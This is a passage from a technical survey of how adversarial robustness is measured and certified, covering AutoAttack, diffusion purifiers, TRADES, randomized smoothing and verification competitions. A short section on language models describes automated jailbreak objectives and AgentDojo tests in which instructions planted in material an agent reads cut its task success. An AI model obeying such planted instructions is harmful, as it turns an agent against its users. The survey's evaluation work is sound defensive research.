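Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow this advice sometimes tested their defences badly. They designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

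| Part | How it searches | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Runs PGD on the usual loss, halving the step size and returning to the best point so far when progress stalls | Errors that PGD misses because of a badly chosen step size |
| APGD-DLR | Runs the same search on a different loss, aiming at nine wrong labels in turn | Errors hidden by vanishing gradients in overconfident networks |
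| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label | Errors that loss-raising attacks miss, including some behind masked gradients |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and looks only at the network's scores | Errors behind gradients that are missing or misleading |

In its basic form, the loss in APGD-DLR is

−(score of the right label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

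Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 1,000, so the loss stays the same and the trick described earlier no longer works.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that used no randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. For the other network its figure was 0.03 points higher, and the designers had used an attack that needed much more computation. The variety of attacks in AutoAttack mattered because some networks withstood one attack but not another. One network kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0% under APGD-DLR and FAB. A network with k-winners-take-all kept its full clean accuracy of 79.28% under FAB but only 20.44% under Square Attack.

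An automatic test can still overestimate robustness, as AutoAttack did for that last network. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered it further to 7.40%, and the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another network with the same defence to almost zero.

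When testers use several attacks, they have to combine the results image by image. Suppose a network still classifies 620 of 1,000 images correctly under attack A, 600 under attack B, and 560 under both. Its robust accuracy is 56.0%. An attacker can choose whichever attack works on each image, so an image counts only if the network gets it right every time:

robust accuracy = average over images of (the minimum over attacks of c)

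Here c is 1 if the network's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. On 1,000 images, attack A produces 380 errors and attack B produces 400, with 340 in common. Reporting 60%, the result of the stronger attack, would overstate the network's accuracy under attack because it ignores the 40 errors that only A found. The average of the two results, 61%, would overstate it more. The sample size also adds an error of about three points either way. Testing more images would reduce that error but would not correct for the errors a weak attack misses.

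### What RobustBench leaves out

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, so Croce and colleagues admit only networks on which AutoAttack is likely to work. A network's gradients must generally be nonzero, and it must always give the same answer for the same image. It must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying, because computing gradients through one is very difficult or takes a lot of computation. Designers also have to publish a paper and share the trained network with the organisers.

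The rule that a model must give the same answer to the same input excludes defences that rely on randomness at test time. Randomness makes the gradient noisy, which weakens standard attacks. Averaging the gradient over many draws often helps the attacker but isn't always enough. Robust accuracy also means something different if the answer varies between runs. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. At a rate of 5%, an attacker who submitted the same unaltered image 14 times would have a better than even chance of an error.

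Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and that their rules may bias the ranking. They chose to cover only some defences because a test of all of them would be unreliable. They also made AutoAttack warn users when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, since that suggests hidden gradients. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the main CIFAR-10 ranking lists 98 robust networks, published between 2018 and 2024.

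### Purification with diffusion models

One prominent family of defences, which uses diffusion models, falls outside those rules. A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many small steps. The defence adds random noise to the input to drown out any perturbation, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. Because this process is long and random, attackers struggle to get a good gradient.

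In early tests, this defence had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced that to 46.88%. *ADBM* (2024) computed the gradient through the whole process, averaged it over many random draws, and got 45.83%. The agreement between the two later results suggests that the first figure was more than 20 points too high.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) then tested how much of the remaining protection came from randomness by giving the attacker the exact random numbers that the defence would use. Accuracy fell to 16.8%, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). This doesn't refute the 46%, since a real attacker would not know fresh random numbers in advance. But it suggests that the protection comes mostly from randomness the attacker can't predict, and much less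 from removing the perturbation.

DiffBreak, a 2025 attack by Kassis and colleagues, went further by using broad, smooth changes that the diffusion model tends to leave in place. In a test in *TARO* (2026), it reduced robust accuracy to 0.0% for two standard purifiers. The test used only 64 images, in three trials, and the attack keeps changes hard to see instead of staying within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget. The result is strong evidence against relying on these purifiers for security, but it doesn't disprove a claim about small ℓ∞ changes.

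A failed attack on a purifier is very weak evidence that the defence is robust. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that used about 2,000 hours of processor time and left accuracy at 69%, higher than before the attack. The gradients had no more effect than random noise would have. A paper proposing the defence could have presented the same 69% as evidence of robustness. Attackers often compute gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this assumption is nearly true of blurring or JPEG compression, but gives the wrong gradient for diffusion purifiers, which considerably change even clean images.

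Simpler defences still fail once the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that use shopping websites. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With added noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The samples were small, at 60 pages, but the drops are too large to be chance.

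### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

Even well-established methods can mislead a tester. TRADES is a popular form of adversarial training that minimises

error on the original image + β × (largest difference between the network's outputs for the original and altered images).

The number β sets how much weight training gives to robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Two of their runs differed only in their random starting points.

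| Run | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A researcher who chose between these networks using PGD would have picked the second, which was about half as robust as the first. Square Attack uses no gradients, yet it fooled the second network far more often than PGD did, which is a sign of gradient masking. Li and colleagues suggest that the network had learned a shortcut. Its training method rewards a network for keeping its outputs similar under attack, which the network can do by making the attack's gradients useless.

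How often this happened depended on the settings. When the network trained on 256 images at a time, it happened in all ten runs with β at 1, in seven with β at 3, and in none with β at 6. Some networks recovered later in training. A designer can therefore publish an inflated robustness figure by bad luck, though AutoAttack would have revealed the error in this case.

### Finding the smallest successful change

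AutoAttack is normally run at one budget, but the ranking of two networks at that budget may not hold at another. Suppose the smallest change that fools network P is 0.3 for half the images and 1.0 for the rest. For network Q, it is 0.6 for every image. At a budget of 0.5, Q scores 100% and P scores 50%. At 0.8, P still scores 50%, but Q scores zero.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore look for the smallest successful change to each image. If d(x) is the size of the smallest one they find for image x, then robust accuracy at any budget is

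ρ(ε) = the share of test images with d(x) > ε,

where an image that the network already gets wrong has d(x) = 0. One set of attacks thus gives the whole curve. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from RobustBench's usual budgets, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet networks shifted by at least two in the ℓ∞ ranking.

They also chose the combinations of attacks that performed best for a given number of passes through the network. Under ℓ2, a combination limited to 4,000 passes did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under ℓ∞, their combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on up to ten of the 13. They can also measure how close a combination comes to the best result from their whole pool of attacks, which AutoAttack does not let them do. But an attack outside the pool might find smaller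 changes, so the curve remains an upper limit.

### When the output is free text

Rando and colleagues stressed that attacks on language models have no agreed budget and that there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. The result therefore depends on a judge, which can make the model look safer than it is by missing harmful answers, or less safe by flagging harmless ones. False alarms of this kind can also make the measured robustness lower than the true robustness, so the measurement is not even a reliable upper limit.

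Several of the warning signs also no longer apply. Without a budget, testers can't check that a larger budget makes the attack more successful, or draw a curve like that of Scionis and colleagues. A black-box attack that beats a gradient attack no longer points to a fault in the defence, because gradients are a weak guide to changing text.

Attacking a model gives testers a success rate only for particular attacks on a particular list of requests, and a better attack can change that rate by a lot. Talluri describes how Geisler and colleagues changed the objective of an automated attack. Earlier versions pushed the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, while the new objective reflected the range of replies the model might give. Success against one defended model rose from 2% to 50%.

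Agents that carry out tasks are somewhat easier to test, because testers can check whether they finish them. Talluri cites AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 test cases in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 69% of the tasks without an attack and 45% under attack. The drop clearly measures the harm those attacks did, but other attacks might do more.

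### Claims that attacks can support

Attacks are most reliable for disproving claims of robustness. They can also support comparisons between networks that meet RobustBench's conditions. A ten-point difference in accuracy under the same strong attacks probably reflects a real difference at that norm and budget, but a one-point difference may not. Neither result shows which network would do better at another budget.

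A claim that a network's true robust accuracy is close to the measured figure needs much more support. The network by Mądry and colleagues has some of the strongest support. They reported 47.04% in one test, AutoAttack later measured 44.04%, and by the time of RobustBench the accuracies measured with the two best attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points. Since many researchers had tried to break the network by different methods, a sudden large drop in its measured accuracy seems unlikely. A new defence has no such history, however carefully its designers tested it. Even for the older network, the evidence is that attempts to break it have failed, and only a proof can guarantee a minimum robust accuracy.

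## Can robustness be proved?

A certificate is a guarantee that no change to a particular input, within a stated limit, will alter the network's answer. The guarantee includes changes that no known attack would produce.

### What a certificate states

Every certificate refers to one network, one input x, one norm and one radius r. In the definition used by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, it guarantees that

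f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x,

where f(x) is the label that the network gives to x. A certification method is sound if this is true whenever the method issues a certificate. Most methods are sound but not complete, which means that they sometimes withhold a certificate although the network is robust on that input.

The definition does not mention the correct label, so a network can have a certificate for a wrong answer. Certified accuracy counts only the images that a network classifies correctly and for which it also has a certificate. It is therefore a lower limit on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper limit:

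certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

If a method certifies 35% of the test images and the best attack leaves 44% correctly classified, the model's true robust accuracy is between 35% and 44%. For the 9% of images in between, the method could not prove robustness and the attack could not cause a misclassification.

A certificate for one norm guarantees little under another. On CIFAR-10, a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009, or 2.3 brightness steps out of 255. An ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to a length of 0.031, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into a single value.

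### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest way to get a certificate is to pass ranges instead of single numbers through the network. For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The most common operation in a hidden unit is ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.2

The network outputs A if the margin m is positive and B otherwise. For the input (0.6, 0.2), h₁ is 0.4, h₂ is 0.3 and m is 0.3, so the output is A.

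Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker may change each input by up to ε. Then h₁ can fall to 0.4 − 2ε and h₂ can rise to 0.3 + 2ε. Putting the two worst cases together gives

m ≥ (0.4 − 2ε) − (0.3 + 2ε) + 0.2 = 0.3 − 4ε,

which is positive for any budget below 0.075. Interval bounds therefore certify the answer A up to that point.

The network is actually robust up to twice that budget. To push h₁ as low as possible the attacker has to lower x₁, but to push h₂ as high as possible the attacker has to raise it. Intervals keep only the range of each unit and forget that both units share x₁, so they combine two worst cases that can't happen together. While both units are positive, x₁ cancels out:

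m = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) + 0.2 = 0.7 − 2x₂.

The answer changes only when x₂ reaches 0.35, so the network is robust for every budget below 0.15.

Computing interval bounds takes only about twice the work of running the network. But in a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further. After standard training, the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything, so developers who want certificates add a term to the training loss that penalizes wide ranges.

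### Relaxations and case-splitting

A tighter method keeps a formula for each hidden unit in terms of the inputs. In the small network, both units stay positive for every budget below 0.15, so their formulas combine into 0.7 − 2x₂ and the method certifies the full range.

It gets harder when a unit can be either on or off within the budget. Take the same network with the input (0.5, 0.1), where the margin is 0.5, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. The quantity inside h₂, z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, now ranges from −0.3 to 0.5, and no single straight-line formula describes h₂ over that range. A linear relaxation replaces the bent curve with a straight line that is never below it:

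h₂ ≤ 0.625 × (z + 0.3).

Substituting this into the margin gives m ≥ 0.375x₁ − 1.625x₂ + 0.325, which is lowest when x₁ and x₂ are both 0.3. The other way to handle h₂ is to treat its two states separately. If z is positive, the margin is 0.7 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. If z is negative, h₂ is zero and the margin is x₁ − x₂ + 0.2, which is at least 0.2. The margin therefore never falls below 0.1 in either case.

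| Method | Lowest margin it allows | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.3 | None |
| Linear relaxation | −0.05 | None |
| Splitting h₂ into two cases | 0.1 | Robust |

The last figure is exact, but every further unit that can switch on or off may double the number of cases, so 20 such units can give more than a million. Practical tools use a procedure called branch and bound, which splits one unit at a time and drops a branch as soon as a relaxation settles it. This kind of verification is called complete because, given enough time, it always ends in a proof or a counterexample.

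Verification can take considerable time even for networks trained to be easy to certify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give results for six such networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For each network, α,β-CROWN, a leading verification tool, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
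|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Regular | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Regular | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Regular | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The 2,994 unresolved images alone took about 35 days of computing. They also leave the networks' robust accuracy uncertain. At 2/255, the regular CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%, depending on how many of its unresolved images are robust, and the wide network's is between 60.3% and 74.6%, so either network could be the more robust one.

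The certified networks are also much less accurate on unaltered images. At the usual budget of 8/255, both CIFAR-10 networks misclassify more than 40% of these images, compared with about 5% for RobustBench's standard model.

### Certificates from a limit on the slope

If a network's margin cannot change quickly, a large margin is itself a guarantee. Let L be an upper bound on the margin's Lipschitz constant, its steepest slope in ℓ2 distance. Then no change shorter than

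r = m / L

can bring the margin to zero. With more than two classes, the certificate uses the smallest such radius over all the rival labels.

Developers usually find L by bounding the slope of each layer and multiplying the bounds. In the small network, the first layer lengthens any change by a factor of √2, ReLU never lengthens a change, and the output layer multiplies it by at most √2. So L is 2, and the radius for the input (0.6, 0.2) is 0.3/2 = 0.15. This radius is exact, since raising x₂ by 0.15 brings the margin to zero.

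Multiplying the bounds seldom works that well. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the inputs unchanged, so their true slope is 1. The product of their bounds is 100, which would make the certified radius a hundred times too small.

The product is much closer to the true value if each layer's weights form an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without changing any lengths. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a way to train such networks with less computation. Earlier methods used a lot of computation to build each orthogonal matrix from other parameters at every step. LipNeXt updates the matrix directly with a small rotation, approximates the rotation with a few matrix multiplications, and corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the data. It also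 replaces convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, with a step that shifts some of the network's internal channels by one position horizontally or vertically. Hu and colleagues proved that a one-channel convolution whose edges wrap around preserves all distances only if all it does is shift the image and possibly reverse its sign.

These changes let them train networks with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million.

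| Training data | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | |
| ImageNet, for a small radius | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | | | |
| ImageNet, for a large radius | 2 billion | 41.0% | | | | 22.4% |

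A clean accuracy of 92.7% is close to that of a standard CIFAR-10 model, which is unusual for a network with certificates. But the certified radii are small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 change of 0.14 moves each value by about two-thirds of a brightness step, and a change of 0.42 moves it by about two steps, whereas an attacker with the usual ℓ∞ budget can move every value by eight steps.

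Size helped most when there was enough data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter network outperformed the one-billion-parameter network on every measure. That fits Bubeck and Sellke's law that a smooth network needs many parameters, though it doesn't test the law. The improvement over earlier work also varies. At radius 1, the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%. At radius 0.14, an earlier network with only 86 million parameters and some generated images reached 40.7%, half a point less than LipNeXt.

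### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing works with a network of any design because it uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, labels the noisy copies with the network, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this combined procedure, called the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

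Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the most common label. An attacker who moves x by a distance r also moves the centre of the noise. To find the radius, we need to know how far p could fall.

Let s be a noisy point's position along the line from x in the direction of the attack. Comparing the two bell curves shows that the move makes the point more or less likely by a factor of

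exp((rs − r²/2) / σ²).

The factor depends only on s and increases with it. In the worst case for the defender, therefore, the top label covers exactly the points with the lowest values of s, which all lie on one side of a flat boundary. For those points to have a total probability of p, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share p of a bell curve below it. After the attack, the centre of the noise is closer to the boundary by r, and the probability of the top label is

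Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

Any other arrangement of the labels would lose less. The top label keeps its majority as long as this probability is above one half, so the certified radius is

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With noise of 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.99 on p, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how far an image is from its nearest error, but for the smoothed classifier the radius is guaranteed.

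Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it by sampling and use a lower confidence limit. Even when all n noisy copies get the same label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is only 0.001^(1/n).

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on p | Certified radius with noise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

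Using a hundred times as much computation increases the radius by only 55%. Hu and colleagues report that smoothing usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image, which is why most published evaluations use 1,000 images or fewer.

There is also a small chance, usually below 0.1%, that sampling certifies robustness that the smoothed classifier does not have. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable in security-critical systems and say that lowering it takes many more samples. But in the best case, when every copy gets the same label, reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million only about doubles the number of copies needed to show that p is at least 0.99, from 688 to 1,375. Having to run the network hundreds of times for every input seems the more serious obstacle.

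Smoothing takes more computation than LipNeXt but can certify more images. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 56.08% for smoothing with 2,000 passes per image, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt, which takes one pass.

### Paying less for a weaker guarantee

In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed giving up the guarantee for each input. Their method replaces most of the sampling with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence is above some threshold. They set the threshold by comparing the quick test with the full certificate on a small set of unlabelled images. The new guarantee is that at most a share α of the time, on average over many future inputs, the test will approve an answer that an attack has changed.

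The attacked inputs will differ from the images used to set the threshold, so the threshold has to allow for that. The smoothing bound supplies the correction. If α is 5%, the noise is 0.5 and the radius is 0.14, the permitted rate on the noisy but unattacked images is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) ≈ 2.7%.

| Method (ImageNet, radius 0.14) | Share of images approved | Passes per image, including those that choose the label |
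|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Cheap test alone | 56.11% | 51 |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | 829 |

The test saves a lot of compute if it works alone and a modest amount if smoothing has to serve as a fallback. But the guarantee holds only on average, not for any particular image, class or group of images, as Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who can choose which image to start from will choose one on which the test fails. The guarantee therefore offers much less protection against someone who uploads a picture of their own choice than against attackers who must alter whatever inputs arrive.

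### What verification tools can solve

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year, one of which withdrew, and that the problems came from 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks.

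The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95%. It proved the property in 1,493 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,082, so a solved problem often means that the network lacked the property. The total also overstates the tools' abilities, because 1,080 of the problems were about sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, so results on individual benchmarks are more informative.

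| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

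The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool solved every problem on VGG16, the largest network, but some of those problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformers were about two thousand times smaller and the budget was only 1/255, but every input value could change, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The solved shares don't measure how often verification works on ordinary images, because the designers of the transformer, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks had removed images that a basic method could already certify.

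In 2026, the same tool won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. The benchmarks had changed, so the lower share doesn't mean verification got worse. A new tool called Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The competition also included a deliberately simple program that ran PGD to look for counterexamples and then tried linear relaxations without case-splitting. It solved 1,551 problems, so nearly half of the problems needed only basic techniques.

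### Proofs that turn out to be wrong

A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it has errors. One benchmark in 2025 consisted of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so any proof of robustness had to be wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT reported 12 false proofs and CORA reported 18.

Whether these claims counted as errors depended on rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could succeed on one machine and fail on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, first requiring counterexamples to work exactly and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance raised the number of wrong answers from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA, and from 0 to 19 for a third tool, NNV. NNV had claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, although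 α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29 of them. NNV's developers say that one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

The 2026 organisers tightened the rules so that a counterexample had to stay exactly within the permitted inputs. One that worked only within a tolerance could no longer prove another tool wrong. They recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, one for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck. A tool called Agate had the most, 955, and its developer blamed a last-minute bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

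An attacker could exploit a bug in a certifier to publish a network online with a falsely high robustness figure. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined a published Lipschitz-type certifier. They trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. These changes cancel out, so the network was no more robust than before. But a bug made the certifier greatly underestimate the slope of layers with tiny weights, and it reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

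The certifier had two more faults. It approved any output in which all the scores were equal, and an attacker with access to the weights could search for inputs that produced one. Rounding could also turn a very small slope into zero, which made the certified radius infinite. The rounding fault came from limited precision, but the other two were ordinary programming mistakes.

Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so its arithmetic has no rounding errors. It also avoids power iteration, a common way to estimate a layer's slope that does not guarantee an upper bound. Calculating the slopes is slow but happens only once per network, and checking each answer is then quick. The program handles only fully connected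 ReLU networks, and they acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain. Still, it removes the kind of error they exploited and shows that a certifier can be held to the standard of other critical software.

### Changes outside the norm

A correct certificate still covers only the changes that its definition includes, which usually leaves out even slight rotations and one-pixel shifts.

Some VNN-COMP benchmarks describe more realistic changes, with mixed success. One tests whether a classifier for indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second neural network to generate sheared versions of handwritten digits. A proof covers every image this network can generate within the limits, but those images may not include every sheared digit a person would write.

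The sentence classifiers raise a similar difficulty. In the benchmark, each sentence is reworded in several ways, and the versions are converted to lists of 30 numbers. A tool can prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all these lists, but it can't prove that another rewording will fall inside that box.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

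Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that current certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that laboratory testers start from an unaltered image whose correct label they have, while a deployed system receives an image that someone may already have altered. The certificate measures the distance from the received image to the nearest one with a different label. An adversarial example can therefore have a certificate too, and in that case the nearest different label may be the correct one.

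They give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, which makes its certificates sound but the classifier useless. Real classifiers have a milder version of this problem. In the smoothing experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, 70.06% of ImageNet images received a certificate but only 56.08% received one for the correct label, so the smoothed classifier certified a wrong answer for about 14% of the images, without any attack.

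Certificates give a deployed system some protection. Suppose it receives an image with a certified radius of 0.5, and an attacker could have moved the original by at most 0.5. The original then lies within the certified region, where the network gives every image the same label, so an attack cannot have changed the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning but reply that it depends on knowing the attacker's limit. An attacker who moves the image by 3 can leave it deep inside the region of a wrong label, where it may well have a certified radius of 0.5. The dispute is therefore about whether real attackers stay within such a limit, which Gilmer and colleagues questioned in 2018.

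Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker. An attacker who sees a radius of 0.5 knows there is no point in searching any closer and can start further out. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would hinder an attacker who can only send inputs, but one who has the weights can compute the certificates without being shown them.

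They worry that organisations will drop other protections because of the word "guarantee", although a certificate against small perturbations does not prevent model theft or a backdoor planted during training. They think the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a deployed system gets. But at the rates in the smoothing experiment, a system that refused to answer without a certificate would turn away about 30% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, nearly all of which had not been attacked.

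## What adversarial training has achieved, and what it costs

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness as certified methods do, but it gives much better accuracy, and the leading networks on RobustBench use it. Its record is therefore a fair test of the claim by Rando and colleagues that a decade of research has largely failed to solve even the problem of small image perturbations.

### Training on the worst case

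Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average loss small after an attacker has altered every image:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a change within the budget, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. For each batch, the training program first holds the weights fixed and runs PGD to find a damaging change to each image. It then holds the altered images fixed and updates the weights. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed.

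Most of the extra computation goes into the attacks, since every attack step runs the network forwards and backwards once more. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each round of training takes nine times as much computation with the usual ten-step attack as without it. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that adversarial training can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, depending on the method.

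Training on a weaker attack saves computation, but the network may then resist only that attack. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) note in *MeanSparse* that training on one-step attacks does not protect a network against more complex ones, while training on PGD carries over better. A network can also overfit to the training images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the term robust overfitting for a fall in robust accuracy on test images while the training loss is still falling and clean accuracy is stable. For one leading CIFAR-10 network, Amini and colleagues measured 93.4% robust accuracy on training images but 73.9% on test images. Without an attack, the gap was about six points.

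### How TRADES sets the balance

Many recent networks are trained with TRADES, which adds the loss on the original image to β times the largest change that an attack can make to the probabilities the network assigns to the labels. A larger β favors networks that are steadier under attack, even if they are less confident on the original image.

| Network | Probability of the right label, original image | Same, after the attack | TRADES loss with β = 0.5 | TRADES loss with β = 5 |
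|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 1.24 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Training with β at 0.5 would favour P, and training with β at 5 would favour Q. The changeover comes at about 0.9.

The best value of β depends on the network. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied β for a vision transformer, a type of network that compares patches of an image with one another. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, but robust accuracy stayed at about 71%. Earlier researchers had found that a β of 5 worked best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that had held most of the records.

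### The CIFAR-10 record

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 44% for the network by Mądry and colleagues to 71% for one by Peng and others. A network that Carmon and others trained with extra unlabelled images, listed at 59.53% on RobustBench, came in between, as did one that Zekai Wang and others trained on 50 million generated images. All the figures below are accuracies under AutoAttack.

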